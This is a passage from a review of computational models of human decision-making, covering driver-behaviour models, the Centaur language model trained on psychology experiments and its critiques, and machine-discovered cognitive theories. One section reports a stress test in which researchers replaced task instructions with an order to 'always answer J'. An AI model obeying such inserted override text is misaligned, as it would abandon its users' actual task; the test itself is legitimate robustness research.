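| Level-1, replying to these rules | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Equilibrium, with "safe enough" choices | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
| Quantal level-k, precision 0.5 | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |

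A driver who follows the accommodating rule waits if there is a safe enough way to do so, and otherwise goes. Under the non-accommodating rule, the driver goes if there is a safe enough way to do so, and otherwise waits. In every column, the two rules' rates add up to 100%, so together they match every decision in the data. Sarkar and colleagues take this to mean that the rules describe unsophisticated drivers well. It could also mean that the rules exclude very little, a problem that restrictiveness measures. The accommodating rule's high score may mostly reflect how often drivers give way when turning.

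The test was stricter for the quantal level-k model, which gives probabilities and counted as matching only if it gave the driver's behaviour a probability of at least one half. A likelihood score would have been fairer, because a model that allows many behaviours has to spread its probability over them.

The equilibrium model has a higher match rate than the level-1 model in three columns and ties with it in the fourth. Sarkar and colleagues still prefer the level-1 model because they found the preferences implied by the equilibrium model implausible. When the equilibrium model matched, the average safety threshold was between −0.84 and −0.94, which would mean that almost all drivers care very little about safety. The researchers could reject the model on these grounds only because they already had some idea of what drivers want.

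### Learning the reward from recorded driving

Sarkar and Czarnecki set the weights in their utility function by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates such weights from behaviour. The most common version applies the Boltzmann rule to whole paths:

$$P(\xi)\propto e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\xi)}$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ is a list of features of the path $\xi$, such as its average speed and its smallest distance from another car, and $\theta$ contains the weight on each feature. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded paths as probable as possible.

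*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) used this method to test whether drivers care about each other. The study used 153 lane changes from the NGSIM recordings, 100 for training and 53 for testing. It learned one reward function with a courtesy term, which measures the inconvenience a driver causes others, and one without it. The version with the courtesy term reproduced people's driving more accurately. This is evidence that drivers accommodate others in ways that speed, comfort and their own safety don't explain. But a driver who leaves room for others may also be avoiding an angry reaction, which the courtesy term would capture too.

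*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) also reports that paths selected with learned weights were much closer to human ones than paths selected with weights tuned by an expert. The Boltzmann version was only marginally better than maximum margin, which looks for weights that make the human path score clearly higher than its alternatives. Prediction scores therefore gave little reason to prefer one method's assumptions about how people choose over the other's.

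Using one set of weights for all drivers is a strong assumption. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) estimates a separate reward function for each driver and evaluates it by how closely the predicted paths match that driver's actual paths. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead learns a distribution of reward functions, and reports that the driving styles it produces match those that people recognise.

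The learned weights can also depend on how the researcher lists the options. Suppose a driver is indifferent between passing and waiting, and does each half the time. If the list contains nine ways of passing and one way of waiting, all equally good, the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$ predicts that the driver will pass 90% of the time. To match the observed 50%, the learner has to assign waiting a value about 2.2 higher than passing, even though the driver has no such preference. This problem hardly arises with gambles, because the experimenter shows everyone the same two options.

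### Simulating whole scenes

Companies that develop self-driving cars want to test them among realistic simulated road users, so researchers have trained large neural networks to control all the vehicles in a scene at once. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) is a benchmark that scores these simulators in closed loop, on how closely their distributions of features such as speed, distance and collisions match those in recorded traffic.

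Qian, Xiu and Tian (2023), in *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, scored 0.4697 on the overall realism measure with a network originally designed to forecast paths. A modified version reached 0.4911 soon afterwards and ranked third on the leaderboard on 25 June 2023. The scores don't measure the share of correct predictions or of explained variance, so 0.49 doesn't mean the simulator is right half the time. They come from the benchmark's first year and are weak evidence of how realistic newer simulators are.

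Even a simulator with a perfect score for predicting human driving would not establish what drivers want. Suppose drivers slow down at a particular junction, either to let others go first or because they worry that a hedge is hiding a cyclist. A simulator trained on recordings of the junction can match their behaviour without distinguishing between these motives. If the city removed the hedge, only the worried drivers would speed up, but the old recordings don't show whether the drivers were worried or courteous. A self-driving car that had learned the wrong motive would also misjudge which of its actions the people around it would appreciate.

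### Crashes and near-crashes

A model's average score changes little when it predicts rare events badly. Suppose one event in a thousand is a near-crash, and a model's squared error there is 400 square metres instead of the usual 20. Its average squared error rises by 0.38 square metres. The difference between the IDM and the recurrent network on HighD was 4.6, so a model could be badly wrong in every near-crash and still have the lowest average error.

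Counting collisions helps, but the test sets are too small to show that a model is as safe as a person. FollowNet's test set has about 12,000 events, which add up to roughly 50 hours of driving. The IDM had no collisions in that time, but most people drive for far longer without a crash. The recordings also show mostly ordinary traffic, and Wei and colleagues cite research in which car-following formulas did not generalize to emergencies.

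Sarkar and colleagues therefore simulated three dangerous situations from a US government database of events that lead to crashes. In the first, a driver has to finish a left turn after the light turns yellow, with two cars approaching. In the second, a driver merges into a turning lane at the last moment, and in the third, a driver pulls out of a parking space. They counted a run as a success if it ended as they thought it should, for instance with the turning car safely out of the intersection.

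The level-1 model succeeded more often than the equilibrium models and quantal level-k, although one of the equilibrium models had matched recorded drivers at least as well in every column. At the yellow light, success depended heavily on the drivers' safety thresholds, and most successes came when the turning driver cared little about safety. Cautious drivers tended to get stuck in the middle of the intersection. The success rate measures whether traffic turns out well, so a model of how people should drive can score higher than a more accurate model of how they actually drive.

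## Language models trained on pooled psychology experiments

A large language model can produce predictions, accurate or not, for any task that researchers can describe in words, whereas a prospect-theory model fitted to gambles can't predict how hard a driver will brake or how quickly someone will learn which of two slot machines pays better. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on pooled data from 160 psychology experiments and called it Centaur.

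The training data, Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The experiments include gambles, learning from rewards, memory and sorting objects into categories. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text by hand, so that each transcript contains everything one participant read, chose and found out in a session. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The transcript describes a tree's leaves and branches, names the key the participant pressed, and gives the points they earned and the points they would have earned by pressing the other key.

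### How Centaur learns from transcripts

Centaur is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-source language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. An ordinary language model learns to predict every word of a text. During fine-tuning, only the participants' responses counted towards the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a transcript with $T$ choices, this is

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(c_t\mid I,\;s_1,\dots,s_t,\;f_1,\dots,f_{t-1},\;c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})$$

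Here $I$ stands for the instructions, $s$ for what the participant saw on each trial, $f$ for the feedback and $c$ for the choice. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the choices, so training optimises the score that the researchers later report. The model's input includes the instructions and feedback, but the loss does not include predictions of them. The input also includes all of the person's earlier choices, which most of the models in the earlier comparisons were not given.

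The researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and added a small adapter to each layer. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to $W$. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in the first thin matrix and rows in the second, and it was 8 in Centaur. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, $W$ has about 67 million entries and the adapter has 131,072. The adapters increased the model's parameter count by 0.15%. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

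### New people in familiar experiments

For the main test, the researchers held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. A model that gave every actual response a probability of 64% would score 0.44, and one that gave each 57% would score 0.56. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur did better than the specialised model in all but one experiment.

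*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint of the paper, lists the scores for each experiment. In that list, the Centaur model is slightly behind in two experiments, not one. Three of the listed experiments involve gambles with described payoffs. A coin flip would score 0.69.

| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices13k | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
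| CPC18 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Decisions from description | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The prospect-theory model was a weak baseline. It used one set of parameters for everyone and ignored both feedback and earlier choices. Its probability weighting was linear, not curved as is usual in prospect theory. The specialised models did not include BEAST or BEAST-GB, which predicted CPC18 much better than prospect theory.

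The test also differed from the one Peterson and colleagues used on Choices13k, because Binz and colleagues held out people rather than gambles. About 16 people answered each problem, so the answers of around 14 of them would have been in Centaur's training data. Centaur could therefore have learned how people answered a particular problem, so its score does not show how well it predicts choices between new gambles.

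Access to the earlier choices probably helped even more. If 70% of people choose gamble A in some problem, a model that predicts this share exactly but has no information about the individual has a negative log-likelihood of 0.61. But people in Choices13k chose five times in each problem. Suppose they repeated their previous choice 88% of the time. A model could then match Centaur's score of 0.43 without any information about the gambles, by giving each option a 50% chance on the first choice and repetition an 88% chance on the other four.

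The 88% is hypothetical, but the preprint reports a more direct test. Centaur's score on Choices13k was better than the noise ceiling, which should be impossible for a model that sees only the current gambles. When Binz and colleagues removed the earlier trials and had Centaur predict each response separately, it only matched the specialised models, at roughly half of the estimated ceiling. Prompts without earlier trials were unlike those it had trained on, which may have made its predictions worse. Still, the result suggests that its large lead over prospect theory came mostly from using each person's earlier trials, not from a better account of how people value gambles.

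### New stories, tasks and domains

The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a new version of the "two-step task", in which a person's first choice affects which options they get next. The versions in Psych-101 are about spaceships flying to planets, and the new one was about magic carpets. Another experiment, "Maggie's farm", added a third option to a task in which people learn which of two options pays better. The last test covered logical reasoning, which is not in any Psych-101 experiment, and used questions from a law school admission test.

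| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | Story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | Number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | Domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Fine-tuning helped in all three tests. The specialised model's parameters were fitted to the two-option task, which makes the fine-tuned model's large lead over it on Maggie's farm less impressive. Random guessing among three options scores 1.10, so the specialised model had hardly transferred. The logical reasoning test had no rival theory for comparison, so the score of 1.65 is hard to judge.

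In all these tests, Centaur's input included what the real participant had done so far. The researchers also ran it without a real participant's choices, feeding its own back into the transcript instead. They call this an "open-loop" test, though driving researchers would call it closed-loop. In the two-option learning task, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. It also explored the less familiar option about as much as people did. In the two-step task, its simulated players varied in how far they planned ahead, much as real players do.

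### The shortcut objection

Several critics suspected that Centaur predicts choices without using the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task information from the history of choices. Centaur still predicted better than specialised models when the prompt contained no psychological task. In other tasks, removing the choice history made it predict worse than the specialised models. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices.

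Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, picked the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best and changed the prompts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
- They removed everything except the choices themselves.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, whatever else the text contained.

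Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and also when it was told to answer J. When the prompts contained only the choices, it still beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand instructions. But they found that it predicted better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones, so it was using some of what they had removed.

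The order to answer J is a weaker test than it seems, because the rest of the transcript still came from a real participant who never received the order and kept pressing other keys. After twenty such trials, the best prediction is that the person will keep ignoring the order. A model that understood the instruction perfectly might therefore behave just as Centaur did, except perhaps on the first few trials. A better test would let Centaur produce its own choices after the instruction, so that the transcript would not include a participant's contrary choices.

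*Centaur: A model without a theory* objects more broadly that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. The paper attributes this to a lack of basic human limits. For instance, people forget long lists, but a language model can look back at anything in its prompt. It can learn from Psych-101 how often people forget lists of the usual length, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will forget a list ten times as long. Good scores on held-out participants can't rule out such failures, because those participants did the ordinary version of the task.

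### Removing the prompt piece by piece

Xie and Zhu and Liu and Ding each tested only four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a larger test on eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. They removed more and more of the prompt in 27 experiments and measured how much predictive accuracy remained:

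$$R=\frac{\ln k-\text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k-\text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, and $\ln k$ is the NLL from guessing at random among $k$ options. An $R$ of 1 means the model's NLL was zero, and an $R$ of 0 means the model did no better than guessing.

| What the model sees | $R$ |
|---|---|
| The full prompt | 1.00 |
| Everything but the instructions | 0.84 |
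| Trials with their content masked, and a list of allowed responses | −0.12 |
| Past choices and the list of allowed responses | −0.26 |

Masking keeps the layout of each trial but replaces the content with vague phrases, such as "some points" or "a shape". In a two-option task with an original score of 0.45, an $R$ of 0.84 without instructions would mean a score of 0.49. In the same task, an $R$ of −0.12 after masking would mean a score of 0.72, slightly worse than a coin flip.

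Masking the content accounted for 75.7% of the total loss between the full prompt and the bare choices. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5%, and removing the layout for the rest. Oh and Gobet describe the 75.7% as a share of "learned information", but they measure it against guessing rather than against the model before fine-tuning, so it includes things the language model could already do.

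This is good evidence against the strongest version of the shortcut objection. On average, the models needed information about what the participant saw and the outcomes of their choices. The accuracy Xie and Zhu found with choice history alone held up on the two sequential tasks they examined, but it was not typical of the 27 tasks.

The test doesn't show that past choices contain little information, however, because a model trained on masked transcripts could have learned to use them better. These models had not been trained on such text, and their below-chance score suggests that they made confident but wrong predictions, since predicting equal probabilities would have scored zero. Oh and Gobet also confirmed that removing the instructions lowers the scores only slightly. If a new experiment differed from a familiar one only in its instructions, for example by asking people to pick the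 worse option, these models might well miss the change.

Another worry, which Oh and Gobet attribute to Namazova and colleagues among others, is that a model may use the content but still rely on the order of trials when that order contains no pattern. Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction in two experiments. In the first, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and each set of objects is unrelated to the last. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions. In the second, people choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Each offer depends on the previous answer, so order should matter, and shuffling did change the predictions. These are only two experiments, but order affected the predictions differently in each, although the models were given no instructions about order.

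### Small models and new experiments

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. On new people in familiar experiments, size made little difference. Fine-tuning improved the score of the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 0.731 to 0.528, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters gained only another 0.019. Their own copy of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur scored 0.524. (They average over tasks, so this is not comparable with the 0.44 in the original paper.)

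With larger adapters, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters matched Centaur, which has 70 billion. At rank 64, the small Qwen model scored 0.513 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.520. Centaur's adapters had rank 8, and at that rank models needed about 3 to 8 billion parameters to match it. The comparison did not include Centaur with larger adapters, which might have improved it too.

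On 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101, size mattered much more:

| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the eight main fine-tuned models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Best model without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat it | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The best model without fine-tuning had 14 billion parameters, so for most of the smaller models, starting with a bigger language model would have helped more in a new experiment than training on 160 experiments did. More of the same data would probably not help much, because each doubling of the number of participants improved the scores on familiar experiments less than the previous doubling. More kinds of experiments might help more, but Oh and Gobet could not test this because they kept all 160 in every training set.

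### Prediction without explanation

Even a model that uses the right information may not explain how people choose. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that psychologists mainly want explanations and that it is unclear what they would learn from a perfect Centaur. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions the inference that a model that reproduces human behaviour shares the mechanisms behind it, and argues that anyone judging a fine-tuned model has to examine its training data closely.

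The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Binz and colleagues say that the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory, and they have used it to help find a readable one for a single experiment. Oh and Gobet don't regard their own models as theories, and propose using them to estimate the noise ceiling so that researchers can see where a theory misses something predictable.

For risky choice, prospect theory would look less complete against a ceiling set by a model that is given the whole session than against one set by a network that is given only the gambles, because the first model can also use the person's earlier choices. The extra gap would not mean that prospect theory is wrong about payoffs and probabilities. Oh and Gobet also warn that their models' ceilings have not been validated for experiments unlike those in the training data.

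### Why assistants predict people worse

Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used it to compare many existing language models. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images. Most assistants people use are post-trained.

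Post-training made predictions of human responses worse in nearly every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that handle images. These effects are small but not trivial. For comparison, fine-tuning on Psych-101 had improved Llama's predictions for new participants by 0.20. The gap between base and post-trained models is also growing. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people.

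Post-trained models may predict people's noisy choices less well partly because they assign too much probability to their most likely answer. This overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because Binz and colleagues found that accuracy fell as well. Overconfidence alone would leave a model's most likely answer unchanged, so that answer would match the person's actual response as often as before.

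Many researchers try to make a language model more human-like by describing the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues put an interview before each transcript, with details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire answers. Adding the interview had an effect of between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, possibly because the transcript already contained the person's earlier responses, which may reveal more about their next response than details such as age do. Descriptions could still be useful when nothing else is known about someone, but this test gives no evidence that they are.

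Centaur predicted responses in unseen Psych-201 tasks better than its base model, by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10), so further training need not make a model less human-like. The estimate is imprecise, but memorised answers or quirks of the training experiments cannot easily explain the improvement.

### Gambles described in words

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get a list of payoffs and probabilities. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) studied 1,000 problems in which people chose between gambles that a language model had described without numbers. About 31 people answered each problem, once and without feedback, and their bonus depended on the gambles' real payoffs.

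In one example, option A pays 1 for certain, while option B pays 5 with probability 0.23 and otherwise 2. With the numbers visible, B is obviously better. When the options are described in words instead, A sounds consistent but unlikely to pay much, and B sounds like a choice for people who enjoy risk. A cautious reader could sensibly pick A, so an observer learns very little from that choice, even though it would be a clear mistake with the numbers visible.

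Marantz and Plonsky fitted models on 900 of the problems and tested them on the other 100, by squared error on the share choosing A:

| Method | Error (MSE) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the descriptions and on numerical gambles | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the descriptions | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o, also trained on BEAST's predictions | 0.0123 |
| Language model answering as a participant | 0.0170 |
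| The same, with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 |
| BEAST-inspired features extracted from the text | 0.0395 |

With 31 people, sampling alone produces a mean squared error of about 0.008 when opinion is evenly split and 0.005 when it splits 80 to 20, so perhaps half of the best model's error was unavoidable.

Adding BEAST in any form did not help. On 104 held-out numerical problems from Choices13k, the order was reversed, with an error of about 0.009 for BEAST-GB and 0.0104 for GPT-4o, a small difference for so few problems. One reason for the reversal may be that BEAST needs to know the worst outcome and the chance of a loss, which are often unclear from the descriptions. Some descriptions were also deliberately written to mention only an option's advantages or only its drawbacks. A language model can detect which option sounds more attractive, and this may have largely determined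 people's choices.

### Expecting people to be rational

The title of Liu, Geng and colleagues' 2024 paper states its finding: *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. An assistant with this bias would misjudge what its user wants, because it would expect the user to work out the odds correctly and would mistake a miscalculation for a preference.

Later results suggest that post-training is part of the cause. In the studies that Binz and colleagues review, early language models showed human-like biases, while newer models with more post-training tend to behave more rationally. In Psych-201, reasoning experiments were among those where post-training most reduced the models' match with human behaviour. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They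 did not test this mechanism directly. The averages also cover many kinds of experiments, so the size of the effect for gambles remains unclear.

Fairly little data seems to be enough to correct the bias. In the experiment on described gambles, data from 900 problems reduced the error from 0.0170 to 0.0121. The 0.0170 was measured after a regression had adjusted the language model's answers to match human ones, so its raw answers were probably further off. But the data came from people choosing between small gambles on one website, and Marantz and Plonsky did not test whether the correction carries over to other decisions.

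## Machine-discovered theories of choice that people can read

Training on 900 choice problems helped a language model predict new ones, but nobody can tell what it learned about people by reading its billions of weights. Researchers have therefore tried to turn accurate models into theories that people can inspect, such as a formula or a few lines of code, while keeping most of the accuracy. The mixture of theories is only partly readable.

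### Errors worth explaining

Suppose a theory predicts that 50% of people will choose gamble A, and 62% do. The theory may be missing something, or this group may be unusual. If the true rate is 50% and 16 people each choose once, sampling error has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. A researcher who studies a theory's biggest errors will therefore spend a lot of time examining noise.

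Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, suggested comparing the theory with a machine-learned model instead of the raw data. They argue that once a dataset is large enough, the model's predictions are closer to the true choice rates than the observed rates are. In the example, there is probably nothing to explain if the model predicts 51%, but a prediction of 63% means the theory has missed a predictable pattern. The method is called scientific regret minimisation because it targets only the errors that a better theory could have avoided. They applied it to part of the Moral Machine dataset, a collection of roughly 40 million moral decisions, and found three patterns, including the dehumanisation of criminals, all of which they then validated independently.

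Normally this requires a huge dataset for each kind of experiment. Centaur's developers avoided the problem because Centaur had already learned from many experiments. Their test case had fewer than 100 participants, who judged which of two products was better from the ratings of four experts. When an expert approved of only one product, that product was the better one 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the time, depending on the expert. The developers worked as follows:

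1. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, to explain what the participants were doing. One of its answers was that people count approvals and use the best expert to break ties.
2. They turned this strategy into a formal model. It predicted choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.
3. They looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model didn't. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer approvals, but a more reliable expert had approved of it.
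4. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting approvals and following the best expert.

In one of these choices, the best and worst experts approved of product A, and all the experts except the best approved of product B. Counting approvals favours B by three to two, but the participant chose A.

The developers scored the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC). It and the related Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

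$$AIC=2k-2\ln L,\qquad BIC=k\ln n-2\ln L$$

where $L$ is the probability the model gives to all the observed choices, $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $n$ is the number of choices. Lower is better for both. The tie-breaking strategy had an AIC of 181.7, the averaged version 71.7 and Centaur 72.5. (Centaur's score evidently includes no charge for its 70 billion parameters.) In this experiment, then, a model with a simple verbal description predicted people about as well as Centaur did.

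In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) later had a language model do the inspection as well. Their program flags a choice when Centaur's log-probability for it is at least 0.05 higher than the theory's. For example, if Centaur gives a choice a 90% chance, the program flags it when the theory gives it less than about 86%. A language model then uses the flagged choices to rewrite the theory's code. After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.72, with a standard deviation of 17.05, and the best was 71.73.

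That best score is probably slightly too favourable, because AIC penalises extra parameters but not the number of models tried. The researchers ran the process ten times from each of three starting theories, so the five rounds produced about 150 revisions.

### Adjusting the parts of BEAST

BEAST is already readable, so researchers can also keep its structure and learn its details from data. This is awkward with the original model because it simulates thousands of agents, each of which either chooses A or doesn't. A tiny change in a parameter may not alter any agent's choice, and then a learning algorithm has no information about which way to adjust the parameter.

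*BEAST-Net* (Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, 2023) rewrites BEAST as a differentiable function, so small changes in the parameters produce small changes in the prediction. A neural network supplies the parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce the prediction errors.

In a simplified version of the 3-or-4 problem, agents who imagine one outcome take the gamble 55% of the time with the unbiased sampling tool, 42% with equal weighting and 21% with the pessimistic tool. If they use the three tools equally often, the model predicts 39%, but 42% of people in CPC15 took the gamble before feedback. Shifting one percentage point of use from the pessimistic tool to the unbiased one raises the prediction by 0.34 points, so shifting about 8 points would bring it to 42%. Training makes small adjustments like this across many problems at once.

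Shoshan and colleagues report that BEAST-Net predicted choices better than the original BEAST and several other models on the largest public benchmark. BEAST-Net keeps everything it learns inside a psychological model, whereas BEAST-GB adds a correction made of hundreds of decision trees. But readable parts can still be misleading. In the simplified example, a model in which everyone uses equal weighting also predicts a choice rate of 42%, so that rate alone doesn't show which tools people use.

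### Theories written as code

A language model can also write the whole theory. Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, built a system called GeCCo that does this in a loop:

1. Give a language model a description of the task, some participants' data and a template for the code.
2. Have it write three theories as short Python functions.
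3. Fit each theory to a second group of participants and compute its BIC.
4. Show the language model the best theory so far and the parameter names it has already used, and ask for three more.
5. After ten rounds, score the best theory on a third group.

One of the tests used the product experiment from the Centaur example. The winning theory multiplies each expert's reliability by a discount factor that it applies once for the second expert, twice for the third and three times for the fourth. With the two products from before, different values of the factor reproduce three well-known strategies:

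| Discount factor | Weights on the four experts | Value of A | Value of B | Strategy it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 0.90, 0.91, 0.91, 0.89 | 1.79 | 2.71 | Count the approvals |
| 1.00 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 1.50 | 2.10 | Weight experts by reliability |
| 0.50 | 0.90, 0.40, 0.18, 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.65 | Follow the best expert who distinguishes the products |

Anyone with a factor below about 0.70 prefers A.

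The theory's BIC was 39.40, compared with 51.97 for the best model in the literature, which estimates a separate weight for each expert. Rmus and colleagues count one parameter in the new theory and four in the older model. With 96 choices per person, the BIC penalty is about 4.6 points per parameter, so three fewer parameters lower the new theory's BIC by 13.7 points, slightly more than the 12.57-point gap between the models. The new theory describes the same behaviour more simply, but it may not predict it any better.

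GeCCo's theories also had lower BICs than the standard models in experiments on learning, planning and memory, though the difference in planning was not statistically significant. In the learning experiment, the winning theory's negative log-likelihood was 26.17, about half of Centaur's 53.58. Rmus and colleagues probably fitted the theory's parameters to the same choices they scored it on, which would give it an advantage. Still, a gap this large suggests that Centaur can miss a good deal of predictable behaviour, which regret minimisation would not have found with Centaur as the reference.

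Other researchers evolve theories, written as programs, over many generations. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite the more successful programs in an evolutionary search. For each of three species performing a classic reward-learning task, the resulting programs predicted behaviour better than the best existing models.

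A search that scores theories only on prediction can also select invalid ones. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks, and in each task only three of the five final theories were valid. Some of the invalid theories used the response they were supposed to predict, and others computed probabilities incorrectly, for instance by producing probabilities that did not add up to 1.

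Kwon and colleagues' system, DisCo, checks programs for faults before scoring them. One check changes the data from later trials and rejects the program if its earlier predictions change. The system also removes redundant parameters. In a planning task, searches that began from a simple learning model reached an average BIC of 221 with both safeguards and 158 without them. Kwon and colleagues attribute such low scores, which would normally indicate a better model, partly to violations of the rules. Without the safeguards, 17.8% of the programs accepted during the search gave different predictions when run twice on the same data. Because the code is readable, a person can find the faulty line.

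### Networks with one to four units

Some researchers use neural networks small enough to understand. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar trained recurrent networks, often with only one to four units, to predict the choices of individual people and animals. The networks predicted these choices better than classical models across six reward-learning tasks and eight datasets.

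A network with one unit carries a single number, its internal state, from each trial to the next. Researchers can plot how every possible state changes after each combination of choice and reward. In a standard learning model, a person's estimate of an option's value moves a fixed share of the way towards 1 after a reward. If the share is 30%, an estimate of 0.2 rises to 0.44 and an estimate of 0.8 rises to 0.86, and the plot is a straight line. If the second estimate instead rises only to 0.82, it has moved 10% of the way. The plot then bends, showing that the learning rate depends on the current state. Ji-An and colleagues found such state-dependent learning rates, and also cases in which a reward made the subject more indifferent between the options.

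Each person provides little data, and even a tiny network can have more parameters than a classical model. Ji-An and colleagues therefore used knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from a model trained on many participants. This gave good predictions with a few hundred trials per person. But plots are harder to read when the network's state has several dimensions. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* describes a way to derive short equations from recurrent networks instead.

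These networks are most useful when people learn over many trials, because a single choice between two described gambles produces no sequence of states to plot.

### Anomalies and written explanations

Regret minimisation is a way to find problems that a theory predicts badly with its current parameters. An anomaly is a stronger kind of failure because no choice of parameters can fix it. One example for expected utility is the 3-or-4 problem paired with the version that divides both chances by four.

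*From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, which also trained a network on Choices13k, describes how to find such cases by computer. One method sets two programs against each other. The first changes the payoffs and probabilities in a small set of problems, and the second looks for the utility function that best fits the network's predicted choices. If even the best function fits poorly, the problems are a candidate anomaly. Researchers then have to give the problems to real people, because the search may have moved to unusual gambles on which the network itself is wrong. Fudenberg and Liang did something similar with matrix games.

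Anomalies show where a theory fails but not what should replace it. Another approach trains a language model to write an explanation before it predicts a choice, and rewards it for accurate predictions. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model try the same problem several times and rewards each attempt relative to the others. For the 3-or-4 problem, the model might write in one attempt that people like certainty and predict that 35% will take the gamble, and in another write that people follow expected value and predict 60%. If the true rate is 42%, training makes explanations like the first more likely.

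A model could write a plausible explanation that has no effect on its prediction. Oh and Gobet describe a study of risky choice by Zhu and colleagues (2025), separate from their work on matrix games, which showed that the written reasoning is causally linked to the accuracy of the predictions. The model's predictions therefore do seem to depend on the explanations, but this is not evidence that the explanations describe how people decide. The model also writes a new explanation for every problem, and someone still has to work out whether these explanations amount to one theory.

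### New theories or new combinations

Most of the discovered theories combine old ideas. Centaur's developers believed that nobody had considered counting approvals and using the best expert to break ties, but both parts were well-known heuristics. The automated searches on the same experiment also produced theories that move smoothly between known strategies. Both papers connect this result to a 2018 article by Parpart, Jones and Love, which explained heuristics as extreme cases of Bayesian inference. An automated search of Choices13k for a compact formula returned a version of prospect theory.

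Rmus and colleagues looked for signs that their language model had memorised the prompts. Its scores were between 0.02 and 0.65, below the warning threshold of 1, so it is less likely to have seen the data. It could still have learned the theories from textbooks and articles.

Theories that recombine existing ideas can still be valuable, since human scientists also recombine ideas. Bartlett, Pirrone and colleagues (2022) cite an analysis of 100 scientific discoveries and 100 inventions in *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*. The analysis found that all of them could be explained as combinations of existing concepts. The paper also describes GEMS, a system that evolves theories using only parts written by people, such as an instruction to put an item into short-term memory. A language model has many more parts to combine, and it is harder to identify them.

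### What repeated searches find

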